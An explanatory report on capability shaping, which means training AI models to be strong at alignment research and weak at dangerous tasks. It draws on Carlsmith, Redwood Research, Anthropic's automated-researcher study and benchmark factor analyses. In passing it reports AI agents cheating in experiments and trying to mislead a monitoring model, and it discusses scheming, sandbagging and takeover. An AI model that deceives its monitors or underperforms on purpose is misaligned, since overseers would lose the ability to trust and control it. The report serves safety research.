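# Shaping AI models to be strong at alignment research and weak at dangerous tasks

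## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Capability shaping means deliberately making an AI model weaker at some tasks while keeping or raising its ability at others. Some researchers propose applying it to the AI systems that will help with alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend and checking that they do. Such a system would be a strong researcher but would lack something needed to cause a catastrophe, such as the knowledge to build a biological weapon or the persistence to carry out a plan over several days without human direction. Developers could then keep using it at a level of research skill where an ordinary model would be too dangerous to run.

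The proposal depends on describing a model by its capability profile, meaning how able it is at each kind of task, rather than by one overall level of ability. Every model's profile is uneven to some degree. Whether a developer can make a model strong enough at alignment research and weak enough at dangerous tasks depends a good deal on how models acquire their abilities.

### How models acquire abilities

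The leading AI systems are built around large language models. These models are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and learns to predict what comes next. It learns most of its general knowledge, from grammar to virology, at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as good answers to typical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

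An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, gives it tools, memory and instructions so it can run code, read the result and choose its next action. Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a network that produce a given output. It is a branch of alignment research and one of the narrower jobs a shaped model might do.

A developer can intervene at any of these points. Removing virology from the pretraining text should prevent the model from learning it. Using a scaffold without internet access limits what the model can do with its knowledge but leaves that knowledge intact.

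### The period the proposal would lengthen

The argument for using AI in alignment research is largely about speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems speed up the research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable. In the other, AI systems speed up the work of handling such systems safely. If the first loop runs on fast AI labour while the second depends on a small number of human researchers, safety falls behind. Carlsmith's goal is a system that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts.

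There may be only a limited period in which such help is both useful and safe. Carlsmith named it the "AI for AI safety sweet spot" in March 2025. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith restates the idea, saying that AI systems in the sweet spot cannot disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place, but can still radically improve civilisation's competence. Because the definition includes the countermeasures, better security and monitoring raise the sweet spot's upper limit even if the model stays the same. For alignment research, Carlsmith adds that humans must be able to check the work for sabotage, get the model's real best effort, and close off dangerous options, including any that the research opens up.

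*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses a deliberately simplified model that places the power of AI systems along one rough dimension. Suppose that a system becomes useful for alignment research at level R and could overcome the safeguards around it at level D. The sweet spot is the range between R and D. If D is below R, there is no sweet spot, and if D is only slightly above R, rapid progress may carry systems through that range in months. The developer can raise D by improving the safeguards, or can slow development.

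Capability shaping adds another option by treating a model's research skill, *r*, and dangerous skill, *d*, as two separate scores instead of one. The sweet spot is then the region where *r* is above R and *d* is below D, and a developer can try to keep a model inside it while *r* continues to rise. The benefit depends on how closely the two scores move together. If every increase in *r* brings a fixed increase in *d*, the sweet spot is again only a segment of a line, and shaping gains nothing.

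Carlsmith treats the single line as a simplification. He expects AI systems to be much better at some tasks than others, so a system of roughly human level overall might still think of ways to escape control that humans could not detect. He also points out that shaping cannot make a superintelligence weak at dangerous tasks, because a superintelligence is by definition far better than humans at every cognitive task. Restricting what models can do therefore helps mainly with the less powerful systems that come before it.

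By late 2026, general-purpose models could finish tasks that take a human about a working week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a second-hand account of measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, reads OpenAI's and Google's internal data as showing much shorter tasks in real work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. Yet when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot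 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

By default, training tends to favour AI development over alignment research, which is the wrong balance for this purpose. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of AI development. Typical alignment research, such as designing an evaluation, requires judgement that automatic checks can't provide.

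### Absent, declined and blocked abilities

There may be quite different reasons why a model fails to help with a dangerous request, such as one for detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal.

A model may fail to help with a dangerous task for any of three reasons. It may lack the ability because the developer kept the relevant methods out of the training text, in which case it gives wrong or general answers however the user phrases the question. It may have learned the methods in pretraining, with later training teaching it to refuse. A user who presents the request as a classroom exercise may get past the refusal, and someone who holds the weights may remove it with a little further training. Finally, the model might well answer, but the developer may use a blocking classifier, a separate model that reads requests or draft answers and stops the exchange when it detects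 the subject. This protection works only while the classifier is running and detects the subject correctly, and anyone who runs a copy of the weights elsewhere can leave the classifier out.

The pathogen request comes from *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), which argues that developers should treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment. Capability control means hard limits on what a system can do, which hold even when somebody tries to get round them. *Position* describes alignment as dependent on context. The right answer for a chemistry teacher may be the wrong answer for somebody else, and attackers exploit this by inventing an innocent context. A hard limit applies regardless of context, so an invented one doesn't help the attacker.

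Their term is broader than capability shaping because it also includes filters around a deployed model, which leave the model's own abilities unchanged. They distinguish removal, which erases an ability, from suppression, which only hides it. Refusal training and outside filters are forms of suppression. Choosing the training data, or training a finished model to forget, could achieve removal, though Siddiqui and colleagues cite evidence that forgotten material can leave traces and return. A capable model may also work out a missing fact from harmless ones it kept.

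For this proposal, it is more useful for a model to lack dangerous knowledge than to refuse to use it. Much of the worry about using AI models as alignment researchers concerns scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them. A scheming model could stop refusing whenever it chose, but a gap in its knowledge does not depend on its motives in that way. Blocking with a classifier does not depend on the model's motives either, but classifiers make mistakes that a clever model can look for.

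Absence is also the hardest of these conditions to establish. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Siddiqui and colleagues list certifying absence among the field's open problems. A developer who claims that a model cannot do something therefore needs a different kind of evidence than a low score.

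### From "narrower" systems to a race between milestones

The idea that alignment research might not need a fully general system goes back to at least 2022. That year, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, set the goal of training AI systems to make faster and better alignment progress than humans. It said that "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains would be enough, and that these should be easier to align than general-purpose systems or ones much smarter than humans. Language models seemed well suited because they were not independent agents by default and alignment research did not require unrestricted internet access.

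Parts of OpenAI's statement are dated. Developers now routinely build agents out of language models, so they would have to preserve the absence of agency deliberately. The statement also saw an advantage in language models coming "preloaded" with knowledge from the internet, whereas someone shaping a model today wants to remove some of that knowledge. One caveat has held up better. OpenAI conceded that even the weakest model able to contribute to this research could be too dangerous to use unless developers had aligned it well, meaning that D might lie below R on the line above.

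Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny made the idea more precise in February 2026, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* They discuss the point at which humans hand nearly all work on AI risk over to AI systems. They want the abilities needed to fully automate safety work to arrive earlier relative to various more dangerous milestones. Their version is about the order in which abilities arrive rather than one suitable system, and a developer can influence that order by speeding up some abilities and holding back others.

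Greenblatt and Stastny give several reasons for caring about the order in which AI abilities arrive. An AI takeover might come before full automation of safety work, though they think this is unlikely, because a takeover may not require all the same abilities. Carlsmith, by contrast, expects that a system able to cause a loss of control would probably also be able to do top-level alignment research, since it would eventually have to align its own successors. Greenblatt and Stastny also want the systems that take over safety work to be as weak as possible in abilities that make hidden misalignment more likely, above all general reasoning that humans cannot read. Automating safety work earlier also leaves more time before other dangers arrive.

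They mainly emphasise raising the useful abilities. They expect three to lag: skill in messy conceptual work, foresight about safety problems, and sound strategic judgement where feedback is poor. They would like to avoid making a system needlessly superhuman in other areas, but they are not sure that a narrow superhuman skill does much harm. Their profile for a full handover also includes the ability to automate AI development work, which someone shaping a model for safety might have hoped to leave out. Carlsmith's target is less demanding here because it allows humans to go on supervising the research, so a restricted assistant suits it better than it suits a full handover.

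### Three families of method, and the main doubt

The methods fall into three groups. The first removes knowledge. A developer can keep hazardous material out of the training text, train a finished model to forget it, or withhold practice, as Anthropic did when it trained some Claude Opus models without cyber tasks. The second limits agency. A developer can train a model only on short tasks, or build a system that answers questions but does not act, as the tool AI and Scientist AI proposals suggest. The third narrows the domain, so that a system works on interpretability, for example, and little else.

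Each family assumes that a particular separation is possible. Removing knowledge assumes that alignment research can do without the removed facts, but some of that research involves subjects developers might want to remove. Carlsmith mentions human psychology, game theory and computer security. He notes that a model with no exposure to them would require a large departure from standard pretraining, and thinks the extra risk of letting AI systems engage with them is worth taking. He is more hopeful about limiting agency, because the components of dangerous agency, such as long-term goals, planning and awareness of one's own situation, need not occur together, and a system doing interpretability research may need little of some of them.

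The main doubt about all three is that research ability is general. Leike raised a version of it in a March 2022 post, quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*. He wrote that most of the time spent on empirical alignment research goes to work that resembles ordinary machine-learning research. A system close in design to a good alignment researcher might therefore speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. Deleting facts about viruses doesn't address this, because alignment research and general AI research require largely the same skills.

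Redwood Research's post raises a deeper form of the doubt. Some questions in alignment research have very little data, so an AI system trusted with all of the research might have to learn from few examples as efficiently as the best human experts. Such a system could also train on far more material than any human sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become superhuman in many other fields. The ability it needed for the research would then undo the restrictions on its other capabilities. Greenblatt and Stastny call the matter unclear, but tentatively think that AI systems don't need to learn this efficiently because they can compensate with more data and other advantages.

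Siddiqui and colleagues discuss the related objection that knowledge in large models is too diffuse and interconnected to remove a hazardous part cleanly. They accept that perfect removal is difficult, but answer that making an ability harder to recover still helps, since most attackers have limited resources. This is a good answer for misuse by people, but a weaker one when the adversary is the model itself, which may have thousands of copies and a research budget, and whose job is to find things out.

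Even a model that is strong at alignment research and weak at dangerous tasks could mislead its developers about safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that AI systems with no intention of sabotage could still produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, because alignment research contains many tasks that humans find hard to supervise. A model that could not harm anyone directly could still persuade its developers to deploy a successor that would. The specification for such a model therefore needs a clear account of what a good alignment researcher must be able to do, as well as the dangerous tasks the model should be weak at.

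## Listing the abilities that alignment research needs

Alignment research includes work as different as running training experiments and arguing about whether a safety plan could succeed. A developer shaping a model for this research has to know which abilities each kind of work uses, because a restriction that barely affects one kind may severely impair another.

In April 2025, Carlsmith sorted research by how easily people can check the results. The easiest to check is "number-go-up" work, where evaluators mainly check whether a clear measurement improved. In what he calls normal science, evaluators also have to ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but further experiments or mathematical checks can settle many disputes. Conceptual research is hardest to check because people have to evaluate it mainly by thinking and arguing.

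This ordering doesn't sort research by the skills it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test its predictions. A model that does only checkable research may therefore still need to reason well about concepts.

### Five kinds of work

Researchers running experiments with a clear score might spend a day trying to make a model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. They write a training program, assemble examples, start a run and measure the result on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), then change the method and try again. This takes coding, machine-learning engineering (getting models to train properly on real hardware) and knowledge of earlier methods. It needs less persistence than most research because each attempt can be short and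 researchers can use a written log to keep track of earlier results.

Interpretability researchers explain a model's behavior by recording activity inside the network, guessing which parts matter, and altering those parts to see whether the output changes as predicted. One of Carlsmith's examples, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), examined a model that worked backwards to choose a false answer while describing a different process in its written reasoning. The engineering is similar to that of scored experiments, but researchers also have to come up with explanations and tell real mechanisms from coincidences.

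Auditors check whether a model has aims or habits that its developers did not intend. They invent situations that might bring these out, read long transcripts, and decide whether an odd answer is a mistake or a sign of something hidden. Marks and colleagues (2025) examined whether different auditing techniques could detect hidden objectives in language models. Auditors need to know how models deceive, but the same knowledge could help a model pass an audit dishonestly.

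Researchers working on formal proof state a property precisely and look for a proof that another mathematician or a computer program can check. They need mathematical skill, and some coding skill if a program checks the proof. Choosing what to prove is a separate problem. Carlsmith classes attempts to define agency mathematically as conceptual research. A valid proof does not show that its definitions fit a real model.

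Conceptual researchers spend most of the day reading, writing and arguing. They may look for ways a safety method could fail, compare research plans, or assemble a safety case, which is an argument that a particular system is safe enough to use. They need to follow long arguments, notice missing considerations and judge how far to trust an untested claim.

A shaped model may not need to do all five. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers could build an AI system as good as top human alignment researchers without relying on major conceptual advances that nobody can test. He would use automated experiments to learn how to judge conceptual work. For example, one AI system could argue for a true answer and another for a false one, while researchers record whether an uninformed judge picks the true answer.

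### Automating experiments with a clear score

Anthropic published a large test of the first kind of work in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, built agents from the model Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models:

- sycophancy;
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a refusal;
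- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing;
- power seeking;
- deception;
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source does not support;
- social bias;
- privacy violations;
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results and code. On each attempt, an agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. After a monitoring model checked the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it. The agents could not train on benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

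Chen and colleagues measured progress as "safety headroom closed", the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that a method removes. For each benchmark:

headroom closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a method raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, it has closed half of the headroom. The team combined three to five benchmarks for each failure using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 90% of the headroom on one benchmark and 10% on another gives a combined 30%, compared with 50% for an ordinary average. A method scored zero overall unless it improved every benchmark. The team also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

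The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the headroom, with 82% for deception. On all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals, though even these were far smaller than the leading commercial systems. For example, the best deception method, which an agent developed on a model with about two billion parameters (weights), still worked on a model 4.5 times that size.

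For comparison, Anthropic collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so lucky measurements inflate it. The team adds that the human participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers. The result is better evidence for the value of many cheap trials than for the quality of the agents' ideas. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

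The agents' methods were often conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of them used the same published approach, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In a separate comparison, 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Human ideas still mattered in both cases, since all the agents had read the same human literature.

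The agents needed little beyond engineering skill and knowledge of earlier work, which is encouraging for someone shaping a model. Each attempt began in a fresh session, with a memory file to record what the agent had tried, so no agent had to sustain a single train of thought for 48 hours. The team detected no loss when it repeated the sycophancy search without internet access, but removing the literature survey reduced the headroom closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each of these conditions had only one run, so the differences are suggestive at best.

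The agents also showed some unwelcome abilities. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the monitoring model about a forbidden plan.

A further trial suggests that the researcher can be slightly weaker than the model it works on. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores a little higher on a general capability index. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures.

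All of this work started from failures that humans had already identified and learned to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### Agents with an open-ended question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, with no score to improve. Authors from the original papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions. One question, about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, is close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character.

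The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as Anthropic's agents. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, further credit for experiments, and open access to the web. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

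The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents then rejected promising ideas after small, weak experiments. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no such detector could work, though it still had about 110 hours left.

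Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures. The agents misjudged what counts as good enough research, responded uncreatively to problems, failed to abandon dead ends, managed their time and money badly, and gradually lost track of their instructions. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than rethinking the research.

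Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the submissions. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team doubt that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon, which could have affected the design or interpretation. To try to rule out another explanation, they repeated the table-data task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold. That agent found better data but made many of the same mistakes, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

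The contrast with Anthropic's study fits Carlsmith's ordering, though the lack of a score was not the only difference. Anthropic's agents made many short attempts, while the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to manage one long project. Some of the skills these agents lacked, such as tracking resources, revising a failing plan and retaining instructions for days, are also part of long-horizon agency, the ability to pursue a goal over hours or days with little human direction. Training a model to manage its own research projects would therefore give it some of the skills it would need to carry out a harmful plan.

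### Work with little feedback

Neither study fully tested the three abilities that Greenblatt and Stastny expect to lag. One is messy conceptual work. The Redwood Research post's example is deciding on an overall strategy for handling risks from AI. An agent that works on improving benchmark scores may get little practice at such work, because someone else has decided what to measure.

They also want systems that anticipate safety problems. Chen and colleagues note that their agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. A researcher has to imagine such a failure before building a test for it.

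The third requirement is good judgement where feedback is poor. A system in charge of safety work would have to decide when to build a more capable successor and how to divide effort between making it capable and making it safe. It could not try each option, because one bad choice might be catastrophic. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore look for general habits of sound reasoning, such as accurate confidence, willingness to change one's mind and resistance to motivated reasoning. They think judgement as good as that of thoughtful human experts would probably be enough, even though those experts disagree a great deal about AI risk.

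Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that a handover could be partial, with humans still making the strategic choices while AI systems take over other work. This arrangement might last only for a while, because they expect human labour to become too slow eventually. Developers could also train models specifically to reason better about concepts, but that might make the models more capable in general.

### Where the abilities overlap with danger

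Most of the abilities on the list also appear in accounts of dangerous capabilities. Coding can support cyberattacks, and machine-learning engineering can speed up the development of stronger AI. Kirgis and colleagues say they could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's ability to do advanced AI research and development. Persistence would help a model carry out a plan without human direction, and knowledge of how models deceive would help it avoid detection.

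Conceptual reasoning is a less clear case. Greenblatt and Stastny want more of it for safety work, but they want as little general reasoning that humans cannot read as possible. Knowledge of how to make weapons is easier to separate because none of the five kinds of research depends on it, although work on jailbreaks involves harmful requests.

The ratings below are rough estimates based on the work described above. They suggest that limiting persistence would harm scored experiments least, while removing knowledge of deception would harm auditing and conceptual work most. The bottom row marks the abilities that also appear in accounts of AI danger.

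| Kind of research | Coding | Machine-learning engineering | Persistence over days | Conceptual reasoning | Knowledge of how models deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with a clear score | High | High | Low | Low | Depends on the failure |
| Interpretability | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Auditing of models | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Formal proof | Medium | Low | Medium | High when choosing what to prove | Low |
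| Conceptual work | Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| **Also in accounts of danger?** | Yes: cyberattacks | Yes: faster AI development | Yes: action without human direction | Partly: reasoning that humans cannot read | Yes: avoiding detection |

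## Measuring how closely research skill and dangerous skill are linked

The ratings above are rough judgements. A developer can look for firmer evidence by checking whether the existing models that score best on research tasks also score best on dangerous ones. If some models are much better at research than at dangerous tasks, the developer would want to know why.

### Separating general ability from the rest

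The analysis starts with a table of scores that has one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models, called the first principal component. When all the weights are positive, analysts usually interpret this component as general ability. Psychologists have looked for a similar factor in human test scores since Charles Spearman proposed one in 1904.

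For each model and benchmark:

score = loading × general ability + remainder

A benchmark's loading describes how closely the benchmark follows general ability. If general ability also has a standard deviation of 1, the loading is the correlation between the two, and its square is the share of the benchmark's variance that general ability explains. The remainder is everything else, including special strengths, special weaknesses and measurement error.

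Suppose a research benchmark has a loading of 0.9 and a cyberattack benchmark has one of 0.8. The table shows three models from a larger set. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented model | General ability | Expected research score | Actual research score | Expected cyber score | Actual cyber score | Cyber remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.30 | +0.10 |
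| B | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.45 | 1.20 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |

Models B and C are equally good at cyberattacks, but B is a far better researcher. B has the profile that capability shaping aims for, but it isn't an extreme case. General ability explains 64% of the variance in cyber scores (0.8 squared), which leaves remainders with a standard deviation of 0.6. If the remainders follow a bell curve, about one model in six will fall at least as far below its expected cyber score as B does, without any shaping.

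A model with a negative remainder can still be dangerous. If a later model has a general ability of 3 and the same remainder as B, its cyber score will be 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 = 1.8, higher than any in the table. Safeguards fail at some absolute level of dangerous skill, so the remainder has to become more negative as general ability rises.

### What the analyses found

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, applied this method to 27 base models, which have only been pretrained, and 26 chat models. They used 12 benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The first component explained 78.3% of the variance among the base models and 70.8% among the chat models.

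Ren and colleagues then compared the chat models' general ability with their scores on WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (The paper reports these figures as negative because it gives higher WMDP scores to models that know less.) The general benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.675 on average. Comparing the WMDP correlations with that average makes hazardous knowledge look more tightly linked to general ability than it is, because the general ability score combines 12 tests and so contains less noise than any single test.

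The chat models also ranged from one with half a billion weights to some of the largest open models of the time, and nearly any score will rise with size across such a range. Even so, some properties did not rise with general ability. Resistance to jailbreaks had a weak negative correlation with it, between −0.28 and −0.43 depending on the attack. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would not rise with general ability, which is a good reason to measure the link.

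These models are now old, but later analyses also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and one factor explained 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined a more recent group of leading models, and the first component explained 79.4%.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a lower figure of about half. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from 2025, broke down the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, it found that the first component captured about half of the variance. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, had a weight of 0.26 on this component. This was close to the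 weights for science questions and programming, so machine-learning engineering was not distinct from other skills.

Epoch's analysis also found a smaller second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. This is modest evidence that a developer's choices can shift a model's relative strengths.

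General ability may also have become less dominant. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though with many gaps. Among the 19 models with complete scores on five core benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. Because the last group is so small, the drop may be due to chance.

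None of these general factors includes many dangerous tasks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that one component explained 95.25% of the variance among 10 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. So a model that is good at one kind of cyber task is usually good at the others, which would make it hard to remove only the most harmful cyber skills. The result cannot show how those skills relate to research skill, because the study tested only cyber tasks.

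A developer who wants to compare cyber skill with general skill can use Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. The index assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

To produce a cyber index, Epoch adds 34 cyber benchmarks to its data and estimates each one's slope and difficulty. It then holds those values fixed and finds the capability level that best fits a model's cyber scores alone. The gap between a model's cyber index and its general index is the part of its cyber skill that general capability doesn't explain. For example, a model with a cyber index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on cyber tasks as a typical model with a general index of 160.

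Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) presents an earlier version of this index, built from about 15 benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These figures compare each model with earlier cyber scores, not with its own general ability, so a model ahead of trend in everything would produce the same result.

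The link may also be nonlinear. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' general ability with their results in capture-the-flag contests, where a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Worrying results appeared only among models above a certain level of general ability. A developer who studied only weaker models could conclude that research skill was harmless, then find worrying results in the next generation.

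### Growth in cyber and software tasks

Researchers can also compare how fast two skills grow. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures time horizons on tasks that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in a self-contained computer system.

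AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Using METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024.

At those rates, the cyber horizon grows by a factor of about 5.9 in a year and the software horizon by about 7.2. The ratio of the software horizon to the cyber horizon would take more than three years to double. Even this small difference in growth may not be real, because AISI's estimate of the doubling time ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model is left out.

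AISI's measurements are also limited because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more. AISI capped the amount of text each model could process, so the results understate what the models can do. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the earlier trend. Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks on every attempt, so those tasks could barely show whether another model is stronger.

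Some of the similarity comes from overlap between the tests. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its "software" trend includes some cyber work. Other skills have grown quickly too. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months in areas including science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, although results for single benchmarks were noisy. On AISI's biology questions, models have far outscored experts with doctorates.

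Cyber skill has risen alongside software skill under ordinary training, so a developer who keeps training the same way should expect both to keep rising. This parallel growth does not show that one skill produces the other, since the two will grow together if developers invest in both.

Two skills can also grow at the same rate while staying at different levels. Suppose a shaped model's cyber horizon was always a quarter of its software horizon. Its cyber horizon would reach any given length two doublings after its software horizon did, which is a little over nine months at AISI's rate. That delay could be worth having for a proposal that aims to lengthen a short period of safe usefulness.

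### Why correlations cannot settle the matter

If a group of schools all teach both French and German, but some teach them much better than others, pupils' scores in the two languages will be closely correlated. A pupil who never took German still won't speak it. Developers have likewise trained nearly all leading models on a bit of everything, and the correlations between the models' skills reflect that choice.

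Krakauer gives similar reasons for caution. Developers try to improve on earlier models with each new one, so later models are better at most things. The models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers train them towards well-known benchmarks. Any of these would produce a strong general factor even if the underlying skills were largely separate.

Differences in release date alone can greatly raise the correlation between two benchmarks. Epoch AI compared about 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types. But some of the benchmarks cover models released years apart. METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same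 order. Comparing only models of similar age and size would help, but it leaves very few models to compare.

Epoch's analysis of Claudiness describes two worlds that could produce the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Capability shaping would be close to hopeless in the deep world, but in the contingent world a developer could often just stop paying to improve the dangerous abilities.

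Epoch treats the Claude models' weakness at mathematics as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code and this did not also make the models exceptional at mathematics. The real world probably lies somewhere between the two, and where it lies may differ from one pair of skills to another.

A weak correlation would not prove that shaping is easy, either. Noisy tests make any two skills look less connected, and so do tests that are nearly too easy, because the best models all get almost the same score. To learn what shaping can do, researchers have to change the training and measure the effect. Anthropic did something like this when it withheld cyber practice from some of its models, and the results for Claude Opus 5 were uneven.

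### Training one skill and measuring another

Researchers have run many small experiments of this kind with ordinary skills. They take an open model, train it with reinforcement learning in one subject, and test it in others. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model with four billion weights gained about 20 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark after training in any one of four subjects. Training in mathematics raised the score most, and training in puzzles raised it least. Science scores improved somewhat after training in other subjects, but logic and puzzle scores each barely improved without training in that subject.

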